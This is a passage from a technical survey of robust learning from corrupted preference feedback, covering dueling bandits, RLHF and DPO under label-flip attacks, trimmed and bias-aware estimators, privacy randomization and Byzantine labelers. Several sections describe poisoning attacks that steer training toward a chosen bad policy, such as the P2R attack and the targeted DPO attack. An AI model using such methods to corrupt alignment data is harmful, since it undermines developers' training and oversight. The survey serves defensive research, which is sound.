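The link function in this proof is equally flat everywhere. The logistic curve is flat only for lopsided comparisons and has a slope of 1/4 at a tie. As a learner improves, it mostly compares good options with each other, so most of its comparisons are close. A variant called RCDB-S uses this fact. For each pair it shows, it computes an upper limit on the difference in reward, and it replaces κ in the uncertainty matrix with the slope at that limit whenever the slope is larger. Its regret is

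Õ(dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ)).

The term with √T no longer contains κ. The corruption term still does, because a strong adversary can save its flips for lopsided comparisons. The last term comes from early rounds, when the learner still shows poor options. It does not grow with T, but it can be large. The next table compares the two bounds for B = 2, ten features, a million rounds and C = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

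| Part of the bound | RCDB | RCDB-S |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with √T | 566,000 | 28,000 |
| Corruption | 57,000 | 113,000 |
| Early rounds | – | 1,327,000 |

In this example, the bound for RCDB-S becomes the smaller one only after about 6.6 million rounds.

### Four attacks in simulation

Di and colleagues tested RCDB on 32 options with five features over 2,000 rounds, with 45 flips. They compared it with three dueling bandit algorithms that have no protection against corruption, and tuned those three separately for each attack. The attacks were:

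- flipping the first 45 labels
- flipping labels at random until the budget ran out
- flipping only labels that agreed with the more likely outcome
- making one poor option win all its comparisons until the budget ran out.

RCDB had the lowest regret under the first two attacks and also performed well under the others. The third attack was especially damaging to the unprotected algorithms. It flips only the labels that are not already misleading by chance, so almost all the labels the learner sees at the start are misleading. The fourth attack did the most harm to CoLSTIM, which had been RCDB's closest competitor under the first two.

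One of the competitors, MaxPairUCB, chooses pairs by the same rule as RCDB, so this comparison mainly shows the effect of the weights. In a separate test with 20 to 200 flips at the start, RCDB's regret grew roughly in proportion to C, as the theory predicts. All these tests used synthetic data that fit the linear model, and RCDB was given C.

### Errors that shrink as people learn

A new user of a music service may not know which genres they like, but their choices become more reliable with experience. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked whether errors that shrink like this are easier to handle than arbitrary corruption. In their model, the person misjudges the difference in reward between two options by up to a constant times t^(ρ−1) in round t, where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1, the largest possible error falls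 from 1 in the first round to 0.1 in round 10,000. The total error over T rounds, which corresponds to C, is at most of order T^ρ.

The options here are points in a d-dimensional region, and the reward has a single peak. Cheng and colleagues prove that every learner's worst-case regret is at least of order d·max{√T, T^ρ}, even if the learner knows ρ. Earlier lower bounds for arbitrary corruption have the same form, with C in place of T^ρ.

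The one-dimensional case shows how small errors can do this much harm. Let the reward of option a be θa − a²/2, where θ is either b or −b and options lie between −b and b. The best option is a = θ. Suppose the person's error always cancels the term θa, so that they choose as if the reward were −a²/2. Their choices are then the same for both values of θ, so the learner can't tell which option is best. Showing option a loses (a − θ)²/2 compared with the best option. The losses for θ = b and θ = −b add up to a² + b², so at least one of them is b²/2 or more.

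The error in the perceived reward of each option is at most b². Over a million rounds with ρ = 0.75, the limit on errors is lowest in the last round, at about 0.032, so an error of this order is allowed in every round. If b² is 0.032, the learner loses about 16,000 in one of the two worlds for each of the two options it shows. (The error in a comparison can be twice as large, which changes only the constants.) Requiring errors to shrink doesn't prevent this attack, because the person never needs the larger errors allowed early on.

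Cheng and colleagues treat their result only as a hint that shrinking errors are no easier than arbitrary ones, because the earlier lower bounds are for different kinds of options and rewards. Their algorithm, RoSMID, compares the current option with a random nearby one and takes a small step based on the label. If ρ is known, RoSMID can use smaller steps for larger ρ and match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. If the errors don't have to shrink and the learner doesn't know their total, the corresponding guarantee can be worse by a factor of about T^(1/4), or about 32 over a million rounds. Arbitrary corruption may therefore be harder in their setting, but this remains an open question.

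The argument is stronger for linear rewards, where Cheng and colleagues prove the same lower bound. Misjudging a difference in reward by c changes the probability of a label by at most a constant times c, so a total error of T^ρ has the effect of at most about T^ρ flips. With that many flips, RCDB has regret of order d√T + dT^ρ for fixed κ, whether or not the flips become rarer. So for linear rewards, shrinking errors are no easier in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms.

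But this worst case is an odd model of a person, because the person's errors would have to cancel exactly the part of the reward that the learner needs to discover. People whose errors don't fit this pattern so perfectly may be much easier to learn from.

### Attacking comparisons of whole episodes

In online RLHF, a learner carries out a task, receives comparisons between whole episodes and updates its policy. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies P2R (preference-to-reward), an existing method that turns comparisons into estimated rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. P2R compares a new episode m times with a fixed reference episode and converts the share of wins into a reward. It skips these comparisons if earlier data already determine the reward closely enough.

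The attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular bad policy. It leaves the labels unchanged for every episode that this policy could produce, and gives every other episode labels that make it look worthless. The bad policy is then optimal according to the labels. As the learner moves towards this policy, the attacker needs to change fewer comparisons. The attacker must know the reference episode's clean reward, and the proof assumes that this reward is zero unless the bad policy could produce the reference episode.

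In a simulation on an 11-by-11 grid, moving right earned 0.8 on average and moving down earned 0.2. P2R normally learned to move right, but under attack it learned to move down. The number of attacked episodes grew more slowly than the total number of episodes.

Yang and colleagues also propose a defense, R-P2R, for an attacker who can flip at most C of the m labels for each episode. Unlike the budgets above, this limit starts afresh with every new episode. The learner must know C and be able to repeat each comparison many times. R-P2R raises the observed share of wins o to

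o + (1 − o)·C/(C + m).

With m = 1,000, C = 50 and an observed share of 40%, the adjusted share is about 43%. If the attacker turned 50 wins into losses, the honest share was 45%, so the adjustment corrects part of the error. If the attacker turned losses into wins, the adjustment increases the error.

The guarantee depends mainly on having enough comparisons. Once C is large, the required number of comparisons m grows in proportion to C, which keeps C/m small. Flips can shift an unadjusted average by at most C/m, so the same number of comparisons would protect the learner without the adjustment.

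In the grid experiment, R-P2R under attack chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as P2R without an attack. But the formulas and settings in the paper give about eight trillion comparisons per state-action pair and five million flips, or one flip in 1.6 million labels. This is a very weak attack, so the experiment provides little evidence about heavier corruption.

### One comparison per episode

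People can't compare the same episode trillions of times, so *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) allows only one comparison per episode, again with a fixed reference. A strong adversary can flip at most C labels across the T episodes, and the learner needs an upper bound on C.

Their learner also has a more cautious goal. It maximizes the average reward in the worst share p of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. With p = 0.2, a delivery robot would be judged by its worst fifth of trips. The algorithm estimates rewards with the same kind of weights as RCDB and then chooses the policy with the best plausible value of this measure. If the learner knows the transition probabilities and the total reward per episode is bounded by a constant, its regret is

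Õ((d/κ)√(T/p) + dC/(κp)).

When p = 1, the objective is the ordinary average reward and the bound is the same as for RCDB. When p = 0.2, the first term is about 2.2 times as large and the corruption term is five times as large, because each episode in the worst fifth counts five times as much as in an ordinary average and the others have no weight. Random errors affect both kinds of episode, but an adversary can choose to flip the comparisons that matter for the worst fifth.

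If the learner must also estimate the transitions in a task with S states, A actions and H steps, the regret grows by about (H/p)(SA + S√(AT)). The transitions must be uncorrupted. Both results also assume that the learner can solve a difficult planning problem exactly, which Ni and Lai could do in their small test task.

That task had two steps, nine possible first actions and four outcomes. Over 6,000 episodes with 20 flipped labels and known transitions, the weighted method's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four attacks like those used to test RCDB. A version that gave every comparison full weight and made a larger allowance for corruption had about twice the regret.

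A third method, which did not account for corruption, sometimes had lower regret than the other two. Its narrower error margins made it explore less, which helped in a short experiment. But the true reward fell outside those margins at some point in two of ten runs with 60 flips, and in all ten runs with 80. The weighted method's margins contained the true reward throughout every run, but it explored more.

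## Training on a fixed preference dataset with corrupted records

Developers who train a language model on an existing dataset can only decide how much to trust each record, whereas an online learner can respond to doubtful labels by collecting more comparisons. Mandal and colleagues consider an attacker who can rewrite both the answers and the labels in up to εN of the N records. In most of the other work below, the attacker can change only the labels.

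As with RCDB, the theory mostly assumes that rewards are linear in known features, with unknown coefficients θ. Estimating θ from comparisons is then a logistic regression. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that RLHF with linear rewards and DPO with a matching class of policies both reduce to this regression. In RLHF, if every answer's feature vector has length at most 1, a policy that maximizes the estimated reward falls short of the best policy's reward by at most twice the error in θ. The main task is therefore to estimate θ from corrupted records.

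### Dropping the least likely labels

Ordinary logistic regression picks the θ that makes all the observed labels most likely. *Trimmed maximum likelihood* also picks which records to keep. It looks for the θ and the set of (1 − ε)N records that together give the highest likelihood. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so Mandal and colleagues alternate between two steps:

1. For the current θ, keep the (1 − ε)N records with the most likely labels.
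2. Fit θ again to the records kept.

They stop when a new fit improves the log-likelihood by less than ε².

Suppose a dataset has ten comparisons and a single feature, the number of correct claims in an answer. In nine pairs, one answer has one more correct claim than the other. Labelers preferred the answer with more correct claims in seven of these pairs and the other answer in two. In the tenth pair, one answer has three more correct claims and the labeler preferred it, but an attacker flipped the label. The corruption fraction ε is 10%, so the method drops one record. It can start from a fit to all ten.

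| | Estimated θ | Probability of each of the 7 expected labels | Probability of each of the 2 upsets | Probability of the flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to all ten records | 0.23 | 56% | 44% | 34% |
| Fit without the flipped label | 1.25 | 78% | 22% | 2% |

The flipped label is the least likely under the first fit, so the method drops it. It is still the least likely under the second fit, so the method stops. Without the flip, the estimate from all ten records would have been 1.29.

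The alternation can also go wrong. Suppose two pairs differ by three claims, the attacker flips both labels, and the other eight pairs have six expected labels and two upsets. The fit to all ten records is −0.16, so accuracy appears to make an answer worse. The six expected labels are the least likely under this fit, so the method drops two of them. Its next estimate is −0.36, where it stays. Dropping the two flipped labels would give an estimate of 1.10 and a higher likelihood, but the alternation never reaches that solution.

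The theorem of Mandal and colleagues excludes such cases by requiring ξ to be at least 5ε. As before, ξ measures how well the data cover the least represented feature direction, here for the differences between paired answers. Under this condition, the error in θ is roughly proportional to ε/ξ. Because an attacker who can rewrite the answers might also distort the features, the method first rescales the features, using a robust estimate of how they vary, and filters out extreme records.

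### From estimated rewards to a policy

How much the policy loses depends on which situations the data cover. Mandal and colleagues prove three results, the first of which assumes *uniform coverage*, meaning that the data cover every feature direction. In that case, the method passes the estimated reward to robust value iteration, the offline algorithm described earlier. The resulting policy's loss compared with the best policy is of order ε·exp(√log(1/ε)), ignoring other factors, which is close to ε when ε is extremely small.

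The second result requires the dataset to cover only the directions that matter for a particular target policy. Its measure of coverage, the *relative condition number* α, is the largest factor by which the squared feature differences under that policy can exceed those in the dataset, in any direction. A single estimate of θ may be far off in a direction that the dataset barely covers, so the method builds a *confidence set* of all values of θ that fit the labels nearly as well as the trimmed estimate. For each policy, it computes the smallest advantage over a reference policy across this set, and it looks for the policy that makes this smallest advantage as large as possible. It must subtract the reference policy's reward because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

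For example, suppose policy A's plausible advantage over the reference ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and policy B's ranges from −0.3 to 1.2. The method chooses A, even though B might be much better.

The confidence set can be very wide. It includes all coefficients of bounded size whose average log-likelihood is within

6εH√d + (2d/N)·log(HN/δ)

of the trimmed estimate's, where H is the number of steps, d the number of features and δ the probability of failure. With ten features, one step and ε = 1%, the first term is 0.19, and more data does not reduce it. Suppose labelers split 75 to 25 on every pair and the estimated reward predicts this correctly. Its average log-likelihood is then −0.56, while a reward that rates all answers equally has −0.69. The difference is less than 0.19, so the set includes the reward that rates all answers equally, and no policy has a guaranteed advantage over the reference.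 At ε = 0.1%, the margin is only 0.019, and the set excludes that reward.

The loss in the second result is of order ε^(1/4) because the algorithm has to find the worst case by trial and error. Robust value iteration returns a policy and an estimate of its value, with an error e of order √ε. To learn how the value depends on the coefficients, the algorithm changes them slightly and compares the two value estimates. A change of size m gives an error of about e/m in the slope, but it also smooths the function, which adds an error of about m. The combined error is smallest when m is about √e, which leaves an error of order √e, or ε^(1/4).

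The third result avoids this loss and reduces the error to order √ε by using a new offline algorithm that also returns the policy's average features. These are the slope of the policy's value with respect to θ, because the value is the average features multiplied by θ. The result also assumes a bounded *generalized coverage ratio* ν, which measures how well the data cover the target policy's average features.

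| Coverage assumed | Order of the policy's loss | With ε = 1% | With ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction | Near ε | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| Directions relevant to the target policy (α) | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus the target policy's average features (ν) | √ε | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The numbers omit every factor except ε. At 1% corruption, the bound that is "near ε" is hardly better than √ε, and its advantage appears only when corruption is rarer than that.

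The other factors can reverse the order of the last two rows. Suppose the target policy always uses a feature that appears in only 1% of the records, independently of all the others. Then α is about 100 and ν about 10,000. With ε = 0.01%, the second bound contains the factor (αε)^(1/4), which is about 0.32. The third contains ν√ε, which is 100, so that bound is vacuous.

The methods also need a lot of data. With ten features, one step and ε = 1%, the second result requires on the order of 100 billion records and the third at least 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second method also calls robust value iteration about 100 billion times. The first result requires about 100,000 records to estimate the reward, and more to find the policy. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and left language models to future work.

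### What coverage means for chat data

In a single-turn chat, the prompt is the state and the answer is the only action. A label shows only which of two answers is better, so coverage depends on how the answers within each pair differ. For example, if both answers in every pair are equally polite, the labels provide no information about the value of politeness, even if the dataset contains thousands of polite answers.

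Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, but only 50 of them compare a refusal with a helpful answer to a question about medication. An attacker with ε = 0.1% can rewrite 100 records, which is enough to reverse all 50 labels and change 50 other records. The other 99,950 pairs protect against this only if their features are also informative about refusals.

Uniform coverage rules this out by requiring enough variation in every direction, but this is harder to meet as the number of features grows. If feature differences have length at most 1, ξ is again at most 1/d, so the condition ξ ≥ 5ε limits ε to 1/(5d). With 100 features, the theorem applies only if at most 0.2% of the records are corrupted. With 4,000 features, about the size of the internal representation in a 7-billion-parameter language model, the limit is 0.005%, or five records in 100,000.

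The weaker assumptions depend on what the new policy is meant to do. If it should keep refusing questions about medication, the 50 pairs hardly matter. If it should start answering them, it will differ from the reference policy in a direction the dataset rarely covers, and α will be large. Developers can reduce α by collecting comparisons between answers from the model they are training and answers from the reference policy.

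### Giving every record its own bias

A different approach keeps all the records and estimates how biased each label is. The method R3M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assumes that the labeler prefers the chosen answer in record i with probability

σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δᵢ).

The bias δᵢ can take any value up to a fixed limit, but it is zero for most records. R3M estimates the rewards and biases together, and adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| for each record so that most estimated biases stay at zero. If m is the current estimate of r(chosen) − r(rejected), the best value of the bias is

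δᵢ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0}.

A record therefore gets a bias only if the reward model gives its label a probability below 1 − λ, which is 20% when λ = 0.8. The bias then raises the label's probability to exactly 1 − λ, which limits how strongly the record can pull on the reward model. In ordinary training, this pull equals one minus the label's probability, so it approaches 1 for a very improbable label, but in R3M it never exceeds λ. This limit works like the Huber loss described earlier and adds almost no computation.

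Bukharin and colleagues prove that with a finite number M of prompt-answer combinations and k biased records out of N, the average squared error in the estimated reward differences is at most of order (k + M)/N. This is the same order as with clean data if k is no larger than M. If a fraction ε of a very large dataset is biased, the squared error is of order ε and the typical error is of order √ε. For example, if 1% of the records are biased, these are of order 0.01 and 0.1.

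However, this theorem does not show that R3M improves on ordinary training. The theorem uses a penalty high enough to correspond to λ = 1 in the formula above. Then log(1/λ − 1) is minus infinity, so every estimated bias is zero and R3M gives the same result as an ordinary fit. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary maximum likelihood already tolerates a small number of bounded biases. Whether a smaller λ helps has to be tested experimentally.

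Bukharin and colleagues combined R3M with DPO to train Llama-2 7B on two public datasets, one for dialogue and one for summarization, without adding any errors to the data. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with the reference policy's on 800 prompts per task. R3M won 64.1% of the dialogue comparisons, against 59.9% for ordinary DPO, and 62.1% of the summary comparisons, against 57.7%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the improvements are plausible but not precisely measured. A simpler method, which trains once, discards doubtful records and trains again, did slightly better on summaries but much worse on dialogue, and took twice as much computation.

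R3M assigned a bias to 1.2% of the dialogue records and 10.8% of the summary records. Claude 3 agreed with the labels on these records less often than with the others, which suggests that many were mistakes, though some may be honest minority opinions.

In simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest differences in clean reward. With 25% of labels flipped, a simulated cheetah trained with R3M earned 21% of the return it could have earned from the clean reward, compared with 9% for ordinary training, so both methods failed at the task.

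### Labels randomized for privacy

Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random flips, described earlier, replaces the DPO loss ℓ of each record with

((1 − q)·ℓ − q·ℓ′)/(1 − 2q),

where q is the known flip rate and ℓ′ is the loss the record would have with the opposite label.

When someone adds label errors on purpose, the flip rate is known exactly. A platform that wants to learn from people's preferences without knowing what any individual chose can use *randomized response*, which flips each label with a fixed probability before the platform stores it. With a flip rate of 25%, someone who chose answer A is three times as likely as someone who chose B to have a recorded vote for A, so the record is only weak evidence of what that person chose. Zhou and colleagues ask what happens when an adversary also corrupts some labels, before or after this step.

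Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers and 700 prefer A. The platform uses a flip rate of 25%, and the adversary flips 100 votes for A. The next table shows the expected votes for A at each stage.

| | Corruption first | Randomization first |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 700 | 700 |
| After the first step | 600 | 600 |
| After the second step | 550 | 500 |
| After correcting for the flip rate | 600 | 500 |

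If the adversary corrupts votes before randomization, randomization halves the effect of false and honest votes alike, and the correction restores both. The final error is 100 votes, the same as without privacy. If the adversary corrupts votes after randomization, the correction doubles the effect of those changes while undoing the randomization, and the final error is 200 votes. In general, the correction multiplies corruption that occurs after randomization by 1/(1 − 2q), where q is the flip rate. Strong privacy requires a flip rate close to 50%, which makes this factor very large.

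Zhou and colleagues prove that both RLHF and DPO face a harder problem when labels are randomized before they are corrupted than when they are corrupted first, and report the same pattern in experiments with the language model GPT-2 Large. The order also matters for system design. If an app randomizes votes on each user's phone, a user who lies corrupts the vote before it is randomized, which is the easier case. A user who modifies the app can skip the randomization, so their false vote has a larger effect.

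Zhou and colleagues also criticize earlier guarantees. They put Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for the final policy at order N^(−1/4) and prove a rate of N^(−1/2) for the same kind of random flips. They note that the theory for R3M bounds only the reward model's error and does not cover the policy. They also found gaps in some proofs in the 2024 version of Mandal and colleagues' paper and considered other results in it suboptimal. The bounds given above come from the July 2026 revision, which appeared after this criticism.

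### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

The methods so far look for suspicious labels or assume errors are random. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) instead ask how much each record could harm training if its label were false. They study DPO with log-linear policies, where the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of a linear function of its features.

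Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let z be the reward difference that the current policy implies, including the factor β from DPO. The record contributes β(σ(z) − 1)v to the gradient, the direction that training follows downhill. If someone flips the label, the contribution becomes βσ(z)v. Subtracting one from the other gives

βσ(z)v − β(σ(z) − 1)v = βv.

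A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. With β = 1 and σ(z) = 0.9, it changes the contribution from −0.1v to 0.9v. If σ(z) later falls to 0.3, it changes the contribution from −0.7v to 0.3v, which is again a shift of v.

The length of this vector is the record's *impact*. Flipping a label only reverses the sign of v, so the impact is the same whether or not the label is honest, and a defender can calculate it before training. *Trim-K DPO* removes the K pairs with the highest impact and trains on the rest. K must be at least C, the number of labels the adversary may flip. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

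The method resembles trimmed likelihood but ignores whether a label is surprising. The table gives each method's estimate of θ from the ten comparisons above, using K = 1 and, for R3M, λ = 0.5. It covers the cases where nobody flips a label, where the attacker flips the label on the pair that differs by three claims, and where the attacker instead flips one of the seven expected labels.

| Flipped label | Ordinary fit | Trimmed likelihood | R3M | Trim-K |
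|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| The pair with the largest difference | 0.23 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| One of the seven expected labels | 0.82 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

Trimmed likelihood and R3M overestimate the value of accuracy when the data are clean, because they treat uncorrupted labels that favor the lower-reward response as errors. Trim-K always removes the pair with the largest difference, which is ideal if the attacker flipped that pair. Otherwise it discards the clearest honest comparison, and in the last row it does worse than no defense.

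### A bound that does not favor the defense

Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the impacts in descending order. Yang and colleagues compare the gradient used by Trim-K on corrupted data with the ordinary DPO gradient on clean data. For any attack with at most K flips, the two differ by at most

(s₁ + … + s_K + K·s_{K+1})/N + K·s_{K+1}/(N − K).

The first fraction bounds the error from removing K pairs, even if all of them were uncorrupted. The second bounds the harm from flipped labels among the remaining pairs, each of which has an impact of at most s_{K+1}.

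The same calculation also gives a bound for ordinary DPO without any defense. Each flip shifts the average gradient by one vector βv divided by N, so K flips shift it by at most

(s₁ + … + s_K)/N.

The closed-form Trim-K bound also contains this sum and adds two terms that can't be negative, so it is never smaller than the bound without a defense. For example, suppose K is 100 and there are 1,000 pairs, 100 with an impact of 1.5 and 900 with an impact of 0.5. The bound is 0.15 without a defense and about 0.26 with Trim-K.

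Trim-K may still be better in practice. A sharper version of the bound uses the actual error from removing the pairs. If the removed pairs would have moved training in the same average direction as the others, this error is zero and the bound falls to about 0.06. But the defender can't check whether this holds without the clean labels. Yang and colleagues state that their result "does not rank robust DPO methods".

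The gradient bound also implies a limit on how far the trained policy can drift, however long training continues, provided the parameters stay within a bounded region. This limit can be large if the loss is nearly flat in that region. Penalizing movement away from the reference policy makes the loss more curved and so reduces the effect of the attack, but it also keeps the policy away from what DPO would have learned on clean data.

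### How trimming performed under attack

Yang and colleagues trained policies on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit discussions. They flipped 30% of the labels in each attack and gave the defenses the correct number of flipped labels. The table shows the KL divergence between the policy that DPO learns from clean data and the policy each method learned, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means the two policies are the same. "Penalty" means the extra penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

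| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact pairs | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for a known flip rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, because those are the pairs it removes. Its remaining error of 0.018 comes only from the lost data, since Yang and colleagues got the same error when they removed these pairs from a clean dataset.

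The targeted attack is designed to move training towards a particular bad policy. It chooses pairs by both the direction and the length of their vectors. Ten flips that each have an impact of 0.5 in the same direction shift the sum of the gradients by 5, whereas ten flips that each have an impact of 1 in opposing directions may cancel out. Trim-K removed only 42% of the pairs that this attack flipped, along with many informative pairs that had honest labels, so it performed worse than ordinary DPO.

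Most of the improvement under the targeted attack came from the penalty, which reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130 without any trimming. Trimming reduced it further to 0.118. Removing random pairs instead left the divergence about 0.009 higher, so the choice of pairs mattered. A method designed for changes in the type of data had the lowest divergence, 0.103, although its divergence was 0.096 even without an attack.

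The correction for a known flip rate was the best method against random flips but the worst of these five against the targeted attack. It did badly against the attack because, by the lemma on gradients, a flip shifts the gradient of the corrected loss by βv/(1 − 2q), where q is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 30%, that is 2.5 times as far as in ordinary DPO. The same factor of 1/(1 − 2q) makes corruption after randomization so harmful.

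An attack on 30% of labels is severe. In smaller experiments with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, Yang and colleagues also tried a targeted attack on 5%. Every method with the penalty then ended up farther from the clean policy than ordinary DPO did. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, the divergence was 0.039 with the penalty and 0.015 without any defense. (These figures cover only two answers per prompt, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.)

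Choosing K is also difficult. In another test, the attack flipped 20% of the labels, and Yang and colleagues picked the K that brought the policy closest to the clean one on held-out data. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice in eight of nine runs was to remove nothing, and in the other it was to remove 2% of the pairs. The guarantee doesn't hold for these values because K is smaller than the number of flips. A real defender also wouldn't have the clean policy needed to choose K this way.

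All these policies used 384 fixed features from a small language model. When training also changes the features, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the effect of a flip depends on the current parameters. The ranking of pairs can then change during training, and the bounds no longer apply.

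## When whole labelers are adversarial

Trimming and the other defenses in the previous section evaluate each record separately. If the dataset shows who gave each label, a learner can evaluate all of a person's answers together. Suppose 1,000 people give 100 labels each, and an adversary controls 1% of the labels. If it can choose any labels it likes, it can flip one from each person, and nobody's answers look unusual. If it controls ten people instead, it still has 1,000 labels, but each of the ten must answer 100 questions without standing out.

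A *Byzantine labeler* may answer in any way, knows the algorithm and can collude with others. One way to detect Byzantine labelers is to compare labelers with each other. Suppose each honest labeler answers yes-or-no questions correctly with a fixed probability p, and call 2p − 1 the labeler's skill. Two labelers with skills s and t agree with probability (1 + st)/2. If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the products of their skills are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A's skill is therefore √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing any correct answers, but it must assume that honest labelers are right more often than wrong, because reversing the sign of every skill leaves the products unchanged.

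An adversarial labeler can distort every agreement rate that involves them. In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) repeatedly update an estimate of each labeler's skill. Each of the labeler's agreement rates with others implies a value for that skill, and the update drops the F highest and F lowest values, where F is an upper bound on the number of adversaries any one labeler is compared with. They prove that this recovers the honest labelers' skills exactly when the network of shared questions is well enough connected. The learner can then weight each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the labeler is right, so one labeler who is right 90% of the time outweighs two who are right 70%.

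### Why longer records limit the damage

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) studies how much error remains when a fraction ε of labelers are adversarial and every labeler supplies a batch of m answers. Suppose 10% of labelers are adversarial and honest labelers say yes half the time. If each labeler gives one answer, the adversaries can all say yes and raise the overall share of yes answers from 50% to 55%.

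If each labeler gives 100 answers, an honest one says yes about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. Adversaries who say yes all 100 times are easy to spot and remove. To avoid detection, an adversary has to stay within, say, two standard deviations of the honest average.

| Answers per person | Yes answers from each adversary | Increase in the overall share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 points |
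| 100 | 60 | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 0.1 points |

The undetected shift is of order ε/√m, because an honest person's share of yes answers varies by about 1/√m. Qiao and Valiant prove that no algorithm can reduce the error below this order, even with infinitely many labelers. Their proof compares two worlds, in which honest people say yes with probability (1 − ε/√(2m))/2 and (1 + ε/√(2m))/2. For ε = 10% and m = 100, these are 49.65% and 50.35%. The distributions of yes answers per person are so similar that adversaries can make the two worlds look identical by adding high counts in the first and low counts in the second. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.35 percentage points in one of the worlds. With one answer per person, the same formula gives 3.5 points.

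Longer records don't reduce the error caused by honest disagreement. If honest labelers' yes rates may differ from the population's by up to 5 points, they might all differ in the same direction. The two indistinguishable worlds then have population rates of 44.65% and 55.35%, and the unavoidable error rises to 5.35 points.

The matching algorithm counts each labeler's yes answers and looks for honest yes rates that would explain the counts of all but a small share of labelers. Its guarantee requires ε below 1/900 and bounds the error on a yes-or-no question by 60ε/√m, plus a term for honest disagreement. A plain average of all the answers is off by at most about ε, so the proven bound is better only when each labeler gives more than 3,600 answers.

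### How reversed votes defeat a standard ranking method

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) considers voters who compare objects in pairs. Honest voters follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which an object of weight w beats one of weight u with probability w/(w + u). An object with reward r has weight e^r. A voter who sees the same pair again gives the same answer, so repeating a question doesn't reveal whether the voter is dishonest.

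Rank Centrality, a popular method, estimates the weights with a random walk between objects. The walk moves from one object to a second with probability proportional to the second object's share of the votes between them. If the votes are honest, the walk spends time at each object in proportion to its weight.

Suppose two objects have weights 3 and 1, so the better one wins 75% of honest votes. If a third of the voters always choose the worse object, the better one wins only ⅔ × 75% = 50% of all votes, and the two look equally good. Collecting more votes doesn't correct this error, because the better object's share converges to 50%.

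Datar and colleagues prove that for some weights, the relative error of Rank Centrality stays above a constant times the share of Byzantine voters. The constant is only about 0.0025 if the largest weight is three times the smallest, but the errors in their simulations were much larger than this bound. With 200 objects and 30% of voters always choosing the worse object in each pair, the relative error was 46%. Kendall's tau between the estimated and true orders, which is 1 when they are identical, fell from about 0.97 without an attack to 0.15.

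### Filtering suspicious voters

Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes suspicious voters before running the random walk. For each object X, a random group of voters compares X with all d of its opponents. A voter can help some opponents and harm others while still choosing X a normal number of times, so counting how often each voter chose X isn't enough to find the liars.

The algorithm therefore tries every way of assigning a plus or minus sign to each opponent. For each assignment, it adds up each voter's votes for X with those signs, finds the median of these sums, and flags any voter whose sum is far from it.

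For example, suppose X has 16 opponents, all as good as X. An honest voter chooses X about eight times. A liar votes against X in the first eight comparisons and for X in the other eight, also giving a total of eight. If each vote for X counts as +1 in the first eight comparisons and −1 in the rest, honest voters' sums average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, while the liar's sum is −8.

Honest voters are sometimes outliers too, so the algorithm removes flagged voters only when a pattern produces many of them, in which case most must be Byzantine. The remaining Byzantine voters either resemble honest ones on every pattern or are too few to have much effect. The method depends on the median being close to an honest voter's answer, which requires an honest majority.

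Sixteen opponents have 65,536 sign patterns, and the number doubles with each further opponent. A faster version splits the opponents into small groups and checks each group separately. If there are n objects, v voters per pair, and a largest weight b times the smallest, its relative error is very probably at most

480·b^(5/2)·max{(log n)/v, √(log log n/log n)}.

The share of Byzantine voters must stay below one half by a fixed margin, and v must be at least of order log n. If v grows faster than log n, the error tends to zero as n grows, unlike the error of Rank Centrality. But the bound shrinks very slowly. For a million objects, the square root in the bound is 0.44, so the bound is above 200 even if all the weights are equal.

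The theoretical rule for flagging voters also sets too high a threshold to be useful. In the example with 16 opponents and 100 voters, it would flag only sums more than 30 from the median, but every sum lies between −8 and 8, so it would flag no one. Datar and colleagues calculate that their fast algorithm would start removing people only at about 10²¹ objects.
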